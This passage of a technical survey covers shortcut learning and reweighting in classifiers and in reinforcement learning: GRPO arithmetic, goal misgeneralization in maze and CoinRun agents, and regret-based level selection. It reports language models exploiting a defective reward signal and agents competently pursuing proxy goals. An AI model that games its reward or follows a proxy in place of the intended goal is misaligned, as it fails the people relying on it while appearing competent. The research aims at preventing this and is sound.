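Removing the object shortcut makes the model misclassify images with a misleading background and a helpful object. It classified them correctly before because the object offset the background. Worst-group accuracy does not reflect this change because it is 0% both before and after.

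Worst-group accuracy is partly justified as a metric because Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers it when it is measured over all combinations of cues. Not every shortcut has to be removed, since the classifier gets all groups right once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. But an evaluator has to test every combination to benefit from this guarantee, and ten two-valued shortcuts have 1,024 combinations.

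In simulations, 98.4% of the losses predicted by the theory occurred, compared with 35% when only half of the training inputs had the shortcut removed. The pattern also appeared in deep networks trained on images with several artificial shortcuts. Alavi removed shortcuts by editing images, but balancing groups by one attribute also breaks that attribute's link with the label, so reweighting could plausibly have a similar effect.

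Suppressing one shortcut may only slightly increase reliance on another. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test on UrbanCars, a dataset of car images with a background shortcut and an object shortcut. Reliance on each cue was scaled so that the unmodified network scores 1. Suppressing the background cue inside trained networks cut reliance on it to 0.16 and raised reliance on the object cue to 1.05.

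### When benchmarks disagree

A method's rank can depend on which benchmark its developers chose. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods. DFR, the best on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes and six kinds of setting. Scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods.

One likely reason is that some combinations of class and setting in NICO++ have no training images, and reweighting cannot help those groups. *Change is Hard* found the same limit more generally. Rebalancing only the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It made no difference where one value of an attribute was merely rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where test images had attributes absent from training.

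Bell and colleagues require that similar benchmarks agree, that standard training do much worse on some groups than on others, and that different methods get different scores. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition against changed backgrounds, meets none of these requirements. Its group accuracies under standard training have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, so no group does much worse than the others.

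They advise measuring how much of a new task's difficulty comes from the shortcut, then using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the most similar value. Over eight datasets, this gave the best result four times and tied once. The gains were mostly small, and on MetaShift the chosen method scored 72.3%, against 80.0% for the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. The measurement also needs group labels.

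Idrissi and colleagues argue that because a few hundred balanced images are enough for a competitive score on Waterbirds, either the tasks are too easy or reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. Mussard and colleagues tested harder cases with up to 144 groups. Simple balancing remained competitive on nearly all their datasets. But with 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels significantly beat standard training on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that training on each class in more styles makes a network less dependent on any one style.

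## How a weight acts on rare episodes in reinforcement learning

A classifier learns from correct answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. A designer can still give rare episodes more weight, but the weight multiplies a learning signal that depends on what the agent did in them.

### Policies, returns and distinguishing episodes

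An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting situation to the end. The agent's policy, π_θ, gives the probability of each action in each situation, and θ again stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r_0 + γ · r_1 + γ² · r_2 + …

Ordinary training optimizes the policy for average return, so it weights each kind of episode by how often it occurs, as standard classifier training does with examples.

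*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze whose intended goal is to reach the cheese. In almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that almost always calls for the same behaviour.

An episode is distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can get less than the best return under the intended goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates such an episode, but not if the mouse's route to the corner passes the cheese.

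Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one episode in 1,000 is distinguishing. Always running to the corner then lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001. On Waterbirds, the background-only classifier had an error rate of 5%, so the pressure against the shortcut was 50 times as strong.

### Two cases: a wrong goal and a wrong reward

An agent can fail in distinguishing episodes for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

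In case A, the reward matches the intended goal everywhere, but the agent has learned a proxy. The mouse is rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but it runs to the corner. Giving the rare episodes more weight can help because they contain correct evidence.

In case B, the reward does not match the intended outcome. The rare episodes then reward the wrong behaviour, and giving them more weight strengthens that behaviour. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes language models trained with a defective training signal until their reward exceeded that of a model trained without the defect. They learned to exploit the defect and lost their ability to reason through the task.

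Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct in rare episodes, just as research on spurious correlations usually assumes correct labels. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual situations. The weighting arithmetic is the same whether the reward is right or wrong.

### Where the weight enters

Many training methods follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises the average return fastest. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, give its usual form, which without a penalty term is

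∇J = average of A(x, y) · ∇ ln π_θ(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is what the agent did, and A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better y turned out than the agent's usual behaviour on x. A positive advantage makes y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Let α be the share of distinguishing episodes. Let G_ord and G_dist be the averages of A · ∇ ln π over ordinary and distinguishing episodes. With a weight of w on the distinguishing ones, the gradient becomes

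(1 − α) · G_ord + w · α · G_dist

To give distinguishing episodes a share s of the total weight, the designer needs

w = [s / (1 − s)] · [(1 − α) / α]

If 0.1% of episodes are distinguishing and their share should be 10%, this gives (0.1/0.9) · (0.999/0.001) = 111.

The weights greatly reduce precision. Of 100,000 episodes, 100 have a weight of 111 and the other 99,900 have a weight of 1. By the survey formula used earlier for Waterbirds, all 100,000 episodes together carry about as much statistical information as 9,250 equally weighted ones.

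A 10% share of the weight gives a 10% share of the gradient only if G_ord and G_dist are equally large. Once the mouse reliably reaches the corner, it succeeds in nearly all ordinary episodes, so their advantages shrink towards zero. The distinguishing episodes could then supply most of the remaining gradient even without extra weight. But if only 0.1% of tasks are distinguishing, 94% of batches of 64 tasks contain none, and weighting has no effect in those batches.

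The other option is to sample distinguishing episodes more often. As with classifiers, weighting and sampling can give the same average gradient, and *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves this under certain conditions. But if the designer can choose the agent's tasks, sampling more often also produces new distinguishing episodes, which is impossible with a fixed set of photographs. Raising the sampling rate to 10% produces 10,000 distinguishing episodes out of 100,000, instead of 100 that each count 111 times, so the random error in the estimate of G_dist is about a tenth as large.

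This works best if the additional tasks are new. If only 100 distinguishing mazes exist, the agent plays each one about 100 times. Each attempt is fresh, but the agent could still memorise the mazes, as the large networks memorised rare photographs.

Many methods also limit how much one batch can change the policy. They stop reinforcing an action once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε, which is a 20% rise when ε = 0.2. If training takes several steps on the same batch, a weight of 111 mostly makes the policy reach that limit sooner. Sampling more distinguishing episodes avoids this problem because each new batch starts from the updated policy.

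### The agent must try the behaviour first

A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 1% gets a strong correction, because the label identifies which answer to make more likely. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't provide this information to an agent that chooses the right behaviour 1% of the time.

When a network chooses between two behaviours, the right one has probability p and earns a reward of 1, and z is the network's score for the right behaviour minus its score for the other. Supervised training pushes z up with a strength of 1 − p, while the policy gradient pushes it up with an average strength of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, these strengths are 0.99 and 0.0099. A weight of 100 would make the two equal on average, but all of the reinforcement for the right behaviour would still come from the one attempt in a hundred in which the network chose it.

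Language-model training often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at each task and compares them with each other. "Group" here means the attempts at one task, not a group of examples. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves this for any group of identical rewards. Multiplying these advantages by any weight, even 111, still gives zero, so the agent learns nothing about the reward from these attempts.

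At a probability of 1%, the chance that eight attempts include the intended behaviour is 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%.

| Probability of the intended behaviour | At least once in 8 attempts | At least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

The problem is not specific to GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a task with no correct attempts contributes no gradient under any of four methods, including the one it proposes. That method gives harder tasks more weight and left fewer tasks with no successes than GRPO did.

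The signal is also weak when successes are merely rare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that, assuming unlimited attempts, the average size of the GRPO advantage is greatest when the success rate p is 0.5. For rewards of 0 and 1, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0.01. With only eight attempts, the average at p = 0.01 is about 0.05, because most sets of attempts contain no success.

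Zero advantages also distort the intended weights. Suppose a designer gives distinguishing tasks 10% of the weight, but only 7.7% of them produce attempts with different rewards, compared with half of the ordinary tasks. If every task with mixed results contributes equally, the distinguishing tasks' real share is

(0.1 · 0.077) / (0.1 · 0.077 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 1.7%

Restoring the 10% share would take a weight of about 720 instead of 111, and the gradient would then depend on very few tasks.

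Upweighting a task with no successes may do harm. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that when all rewards are equal, only this penalty affects the policy, which can make the policy drift or lose progress on hard tasks. A weight applied to the whole loss would multiply the penalty too, so applying it to the advantage alone is probably safer.

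A different problem arises when the shortcut and the intended method both earn full reward. Suppose an agent succeeds by the shortcut in half of its attempts and by the intended method in 1%, and fails in the rest. About 92% of sets of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures but no example of the intended method. The update then reinforces the shortcut. *F-GRPO* (2026) finds that such updates can reduce the probability of correct behaviours that were not sampled.

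Making more attempts at the rare tasks and raising the starting probability through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations both address the cause directly. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a probability of 1% at least once. If demonstrations raised that probability to 20%, eight attempts would include the behaviour 83% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to make a target behaviour more or less likely before reinforcement learning begins.

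### Group DRO in language-model training

Researchers have adapted group DRO to several kinds of language-model training. The earliest of these studies, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), avoids the exploration problem because the model learns from existing comparisons between responses and does not have to produce the responses itself. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

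Their method updates the group weights as group DRO does for classifiers. They tested it on a language model with two billion parameters, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with each country as a group. The most popular answer in a country counted as preferred, and a random alternative as rejected.

The robust version had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary one. Its weights rose for the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order above, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions. Inverse-size weights would then have favoured China, which had 309, over both.

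Since DPO uses the logistic loss, fixed positive weights should eventually lose their effect here too, at least for a model with fixed features that can order every training pair correctly. The survey experiment did not test this inference.

Group DRO is harder to adapt to an agent that learns from its own attempts, because a group's loss no longer measures how badly the agent is doing. The GRPO loss can be zero whether every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Ramesh and colleagues (2026) therefore set the weights by reward instead of loss.

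They also found that strict worst-group training was unstable. Almost all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and training neglected an arithmetic puzzle for long periods. They therefore combined each task's reward with its recent rate of improvement, so that a weak task gets less extra weight while it is improving quickly.

To make the weights take effect, the sampler discards tasks whose attempts all score the same, since these give zero advantages, and keeps sampling until each group has its intended share of the remaining tasks. If 90% of a group's tasks are discarded, the sampler initially draws that group up to ten times as often, subject to a cap.

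In experiments with logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and pattern completion, the method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and by about 6 points over DAPO, a variant that also discards zero-advantage tasks but does not reweight the groups. Much of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from the way DAPO trains rather than from the group weights. With a larger model and a more varied set of tasks, the gain over DAPO was 12.6 points.

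Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them. Their Prompt-GDRO method multiplies the advantages of each difficulty group by

exp(η_q · S_b)

where S_b is a running average of the group's loss, with limits on its size. On a model with four billion parameters, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. In a smaller test, worst-group accuracy on single attempts rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

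The objection to using the GRPO loss seems to apply here, because the advantages for each task average zero just after the agent has made its attempts, whether the task is easy or hard. Even so, the weights settled mostly on groups of intermediate difficulty, where learning is possible.

A second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes the number of attempts instead of the weights, keeping the average at four per task. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of a group's gradient variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many attempts. Rollout-GDRO raised the same score from 56.3% to 62.3%. It is the more promising of the two for rare behaviours, because extra attempts can turn a zero advantage into a useful one, which a weight cannot do.

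*DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) trained small models on 4,000 examples, 75% of them from one subject. These models did better on that subject and worse on others than models trained on balanced data, so comparing attempts within a task does not correct for how often each kind of task appears. To correct for this, *DISCO* adjusts rewards for each subject's frequency and difficulty. *QoQ-Med* (2025) does something similar for clinical data.

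*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes both reward learning and policy training robust, and reports better performance on unfamiliar tasks.

The experiments on countries, difficulty levels, tasks and subjects did not group examples by combinations of a correct behaviour and a spurious attribute. Their results show that adaptive weights can help a neglected group, but they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. Grouping by difficulty could even be misleading. In case A, the hard groups would mix distinguishing tasks with tasks that are hard for other reasons. In case B, tasks where the agent earns full reward through a loophole would look easy and lose weight.

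### Experiments with real shortcuts

An experiment on tool use is closer to the original problem. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag resembling a web index reference. They then added the cue to mathematics problems and counted the model's unnecessary searches.

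With the web-index tag, the model searched on 40.1% of primary-school mathematics problems, compared with 0.9% without it. Programming cues attached to the mathematics training problems had little effect on factual questions. During training, the model had improved at factual questions but hardly at mathematics. This fits the policy gradient, in which a cue can become linked to a behaviour only if training reinforces that behaviour. The cue's meaning also matters, since programming cues attached to factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

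Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which the cue was an instruction about how to format the final answer, and varied how often it appeared with a question that required a search.

| Share of cued training questions that called for a search | Increase in searches on difficult mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
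| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

Changing these shares is close to reweighting by sampling. Moving from 80% to 70% is equivalent to giving cued mathematics problems a weight of about 1.7. At 100%, there are no such problems to reweight. But Yang and colleagues changed the data and did not test group DRO or any other reweighting method. They also ran each setting only once, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not recur elsewhere.

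Reweighting has been tested directly against spurious attributes in reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score responses. An agent then trains on those scores, so a shortcut in the reward model can become case B for the agent. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that favoured long and heavily formatted responses. For each training pair, they estimated how increasing its weight would change the losses on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. They then chose weights predicted to improve the part where style favours the wrong response, at the expense of the part where style favours the right one.

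Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style was misleading and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style was helpful, as expected of a model that relies less on style. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But the weights came from losses on the same benchmark, so a separate benchmark is a better check of general quality, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. Weights calculated with a nine-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models with two billion and 27 billion parameters.

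*DynaCF* (2026) also weights pairs to discourage shortcuts in reward models. It uses simple rules to change surface features while keeping the main content of the preferred response. Pairs that it cannot alter this way keep their original weight.

Another approach adds the missing evidence instead of reweighting what exists. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties to DPO: pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, with the winner chosen at random. For a model with fixed features, the gradient of a tie is

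(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in spurious features, m is how strongly the model currently prefers one response, and β is a constant. If m is zero, the tie has no effect at any weight, because the model is already indifferent to the feature in that pair. Choosing ties with a large m gave similar reductions in reliance on spurious features with fewer ties than choosing at random.

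### Error sets and last layers for a policy

A reinforcement learning version of Just Train Twice would train a first agent, collect the episodes in which it failed, and train a second agent with the tasks from those episodes sampled more often. The studies above did not test this procedure against a proxy goal, so any claim about how it would behave is an inference.

The main problem would be failures unrelated to the proxy. Suppose distinguishing episodes are 0.1% of the total, and an agent fails in all of them and in 2% of ordinary episodes. Distinguishing episodes then account for less than 5% of its failures, so they would get only about 2.4% of the total weight even if the error set received half of it. Some of the other failures may come from tasks that no policy can solve, which is one reason to select episodes by regret instead of by low return.

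Last-layer retraining would keep a policy network's features and refit only the layer that chooses actions, using equal numbers of ordinary and distinguishing episodes. If the correct actions are known, this layer can be refit with supervised learning. Otherwise, the agent still has to discover them by trial and error.

For last-layer retraining to work, the features would have to contain enough information about the intended goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found 11 internal channels that track the position of the cheese, and editing even one of them could redirect the mouse. But the correct turn also depends on the walls, and a linear last layer cannot work out a route. If the features just before that layer encode only the route to the corner, refitting it will not make the mouse go to the cheese. Last-layer retraining is therefore less likely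 to work for this kind of policy than for a bird classifier, where the last layer only has to choose between two labels.

The theory is more favourable for preference data. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prove that when training changes only the last layer, their version of group DRO has the same kind of convergence guarantee that the original has for convex losses. They tested policies of this form on 300 artificial comparisons with features designed in advance, so the experiments don't show whether a language model's own features separate the intended goal from its proxy.

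## Selecting distinguishing episodes by regret

A designer who knows which episodes are distinguishing can sample them more often. Otherwise, the training program has to find them. It can look for episodes with high regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible return in an episode and the return the current policy obtains. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret in episodes where the proxy leads it away from the reward.

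### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

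The agent picks up many of the moved coins. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it probably collected most of these coins in passing. A success rate well above zero is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal.

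Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Moving the coin within a small part of the level can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But this may not hold in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always somewhere near the upper right corner, and found that it kept heading for the corner unless the region containing the cheese was quite large.

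### Why average return permits the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how rare distinguishing episodes can be before training fails to rule out the proxy. They worked with levels, each a fixed configuration of the game, such as a maze with its walls and the starting positions of the mouse and the cheese.

Let V_k(π) be the average return of policy π in level k under the intended goal, and let V_k* be the best possible return there. The regret is

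G_k(π) = V_k* − V_k(π)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal has regret above C under the intended goal.

The problem arises when the mix of levels changes between training and deployment. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and in deployment this share rises to β. The change is worrying when α is near zero and β is near one, as when a mouse trained with cheese in the corner enters a house where the cheese could be anywhere.

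Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it returns a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, this policy may pursue the proxy everywhere.

To see why, take a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and has a regret above C in each distinguishing one. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. If returns lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

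average loss in training ≤ α · 1 ≤ ε

and training may stop there. In deployment, its average loss is more than β · C. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that training may return such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn. This policy's average loss in training is more than α · C, so it fails the test once the share α reaches ε / C, or 2% in the example. Policies that follow the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels could still pass.

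### Why worst-case regret does not

The alternative is to minimise the highest regret over all levels:

min over π of [ max over k of G_k(π) ]

This objective resembles group DRO, but it treats each level as its own group and uses excess loss instead of loss. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, for any α and β.

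The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can behave optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε. This bound does not depend on how often distinguishing levels appear in training.

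Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels is also within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. This holds whichever training method produced the policy.

The guarantee assumes that the search can find the level with the highest regret. If the search returns a level whose regret is η below the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η. If it never reaches a distinguishing level, η could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

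The first step of the proof also fails if the policy cannot observe the level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse can open only one. A mouse that chooses the left door with probability p has a regret of 1 − p when the cheese is on the left and p when it is on the right. Its lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.5.

Once the mouse's worst-case regret is 0.5, reducing a regret of 0.4 in a fully visible maze does not improve the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term g to the bound, which becomes ε + g. The term g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment consists only of visible mazes, g is 0.5 and the guarantee is weak.

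*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in training. Training kept selecting levels where regret could not fall any further, so learning stagnated even though the agent could still have improved on other levels. The paper's refined objective keeps the worst-case guarantee, and agents trained with its algorithm continued to learn. The experiments below avoid the problem because the mouse observes the whole maze.

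### Turning regret into a sampling rule

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the idea of training on levels chosen for their regret. Its method trains a second network, the teacher, to design levels that maximise the agent's regret. Such teachers are hard to train, so later methods select or edit levels instead. In effect, they upweight high-regret levels by sampling them more often.

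Prioritised level replay keeps a buffer of levels in which the agent has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the version developed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). This version chooses at random between two operations.

1. Generate new levels at random, run the agent in them without updating its policy, and estimate its regret. Levels with high enough regret enter the buffer.
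2. Draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them, and update their regret estimates.

Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for not training the agent on new levels. If a share p of the training data comes from high-regret levels and the rest from random ones, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible, for returns between 0 and 1. This bound is 1 at p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing, and it falls to zero only when the agent trains only on high-regret levels.

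ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), adds a third operation, editing. It makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding or removing a wall, then estimates the regret of the edited levels and keeps those with high regret. This relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret, so that one useful level can lead to many more.

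Both methods need a number for the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two:

exact regret = best possible return − current average return

estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − current average return

In a maze with one piece of cheese, the best return depends only on the length d of the shortest path. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is 0.999^(d−1), or about 0.98 for a path of 20 steps. The estimate doesn't require finding the shortest path, but it depends on the agent having done well in that level at least once.

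### Three maze tasks

All three tasks use mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, with random walls and a limit of 128 steps. The reward always matches the intended goal.

| Task | Rewarded for | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
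| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

With ordinary random sampling, the agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones.

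The 10% threshold is surprisingly high. The published settings imply that training with random sampling used roughly 1.6 million mazes in Cheese in the Corner. When 1% of mazes were distinguishing, the agent trained on about 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner, so the total number of such mazes was not the main obstacle.

At the same 1% share, every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese, and some did so at lower shares. These methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, working in all three tasks at every share above zero. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust regret-based method overall.

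The regret-based methods also used about twice as much computing time, because they had to run the agent in levels it did not train on. To test whether longer training could replace these methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended random sampling on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish, which fits the first theorem because longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, random sampling still produced agents that were less robust than most of the regret-based agents were after 200 million steps, so extra computing time does not explain the regret-based methods' advantage on this task.

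Part of the difficulty may be that a proxy learned early is hard to unlearn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained them on a second object. The agents kept their preferences from the first stage, even for features the second object did not have. When the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. By analogy, a mouse that already heads for the corner might learn less about cheese from each distinguishing maze. Brown and Young did not test regret-based selection, so this is a conjecture.

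Robustness also depends on how easily the agent can perceive each feature. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once. With a single copy of each, all methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained with random sampling much more likely to pursue the proxy, but had little effect on those trained with regret-based methods.

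Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze fixed and tried the cheese in 122 places. Some agents with high average returns still failed at particular positions. A good average over distinguishing levels can hide these failures, much as average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group.

### Levels that training never samples

Level replay can only replay levels that have already been sampled, so distinguishing levels that random sampling never produces cannot enter the buffer, and very rare ones fill only a small part of it.

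By a rough calculation, level replay with the published settings would generate about 3 million new mazes in a run of 200 million training steps. If 1% of these were distinguishing mazes, there would be about 31,000, enough to fill the buffer's 4,096 places several times. If only 0.01% were, there would be about 310, which could fill at most 8% of the buffer.

ACCEL can work with fewer distinguishing mazes because it makes edited copies of them. By the same calculation, it would generate only about 16 at a share of 0.001%, which was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization with exact regret. In the main experiments, edits to Cheese in the Corner could change walls or the mouse's starting position but not move the cheese, so every copy of a distinguishing maze kept its cheese away from the corner.

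Performance depends heavily on which edits are allowed. In one variant, the cheese in each edited maze was returned to the corner with probability 1 − α, which undid most of the benefit of copying and lowered performance. In another, an edit could move the cheese anywhere. This variant filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes and prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the randomly generated mazes were distinguishing.

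ACCEL can therefore create distinguishing episodes that are missing from the data, which reweighting a fixed dataset cannot do. But the designer has to supply an editor that can change the relevant feature, in this case the position of the cheese. The designer does not need to know that the corner is a shortcut.

Better optimisation does not help if no training level distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but different ones elsewhere. Even if a training process always returns a capable agent that behaves optimally in all the training environments, that agent may pursue the wrong goal in new environments.

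### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used estimated regret. It did well when it used exact regret, so the estimate caused the poor performance.

The estimate uses the highest return the agent has had in a level, and high returns are hard to reach by chance when there are only three chests. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9 in both an ordinary and a distinguishing level. In the ordinary level, the agent now averages 2.5 and has once scored 2.9, so the estimated regret is 0.4, which is correct. In the distinguishing level, it averages 1.5 and has never scored above 1.7, so the estimated regret is 0.2, although the true regret is 1.4. The program therefore prioritizes the ordinary level.

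Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage here. Level replay with the same estimate also failed to increase the share of distinguishing levels, but ACCEL then made edited copies of the levels it had wrongly chosen.

The true regret can also be small in this task. An agent that spends 50 extra steps collecting keys, and so opens all three chests 50 steps late, loses at most 0.15 through discounting. It loses much more only if it runs out of time. In Cheese in the Corner, by contrast, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses nearly the whole return. Even a rough estimate of regret is therefore enough to identify the distinguishing mazes, once the mouse has found the cheese in them by accident.

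Exact regret is rarely available outside such games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls it intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate shortest paths for the mazes, and for Keys and Chests their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. A designer with such a program could often use it to solve the task directly. The exact-regret results are best read as the target for a good estimator, and the estimated-regret results as what was achievable in 2025.

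Later work has concentrated on better estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments. Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, outperformed those estimates in experiments on general performance. Those results don't show whether it would also find levels that expose a proxy goal, since a distinguishing level can be easy to solve.

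*PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. It uses this score instead of a regret estimate partly because errors in the agent's predictions of its return carry over to the usual regret estimates. The score measures actual learning, but it could be low for a distinguishing level in which the agent has not yet found the reward.

### Regret compared with loss

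Just Train Twice upweights misclassified examples, and group DRO upweights groups with high losses. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is to upweight levels with low returns, which doesn't require estimating the best achievable return. But some levels have low returns whatever the agent does.

Consider a mouse that always goes to the corner, in three mazes where any path to the cheese takes 20 steps.

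| Maze | Best return | Current return | Loss (1 − current return) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
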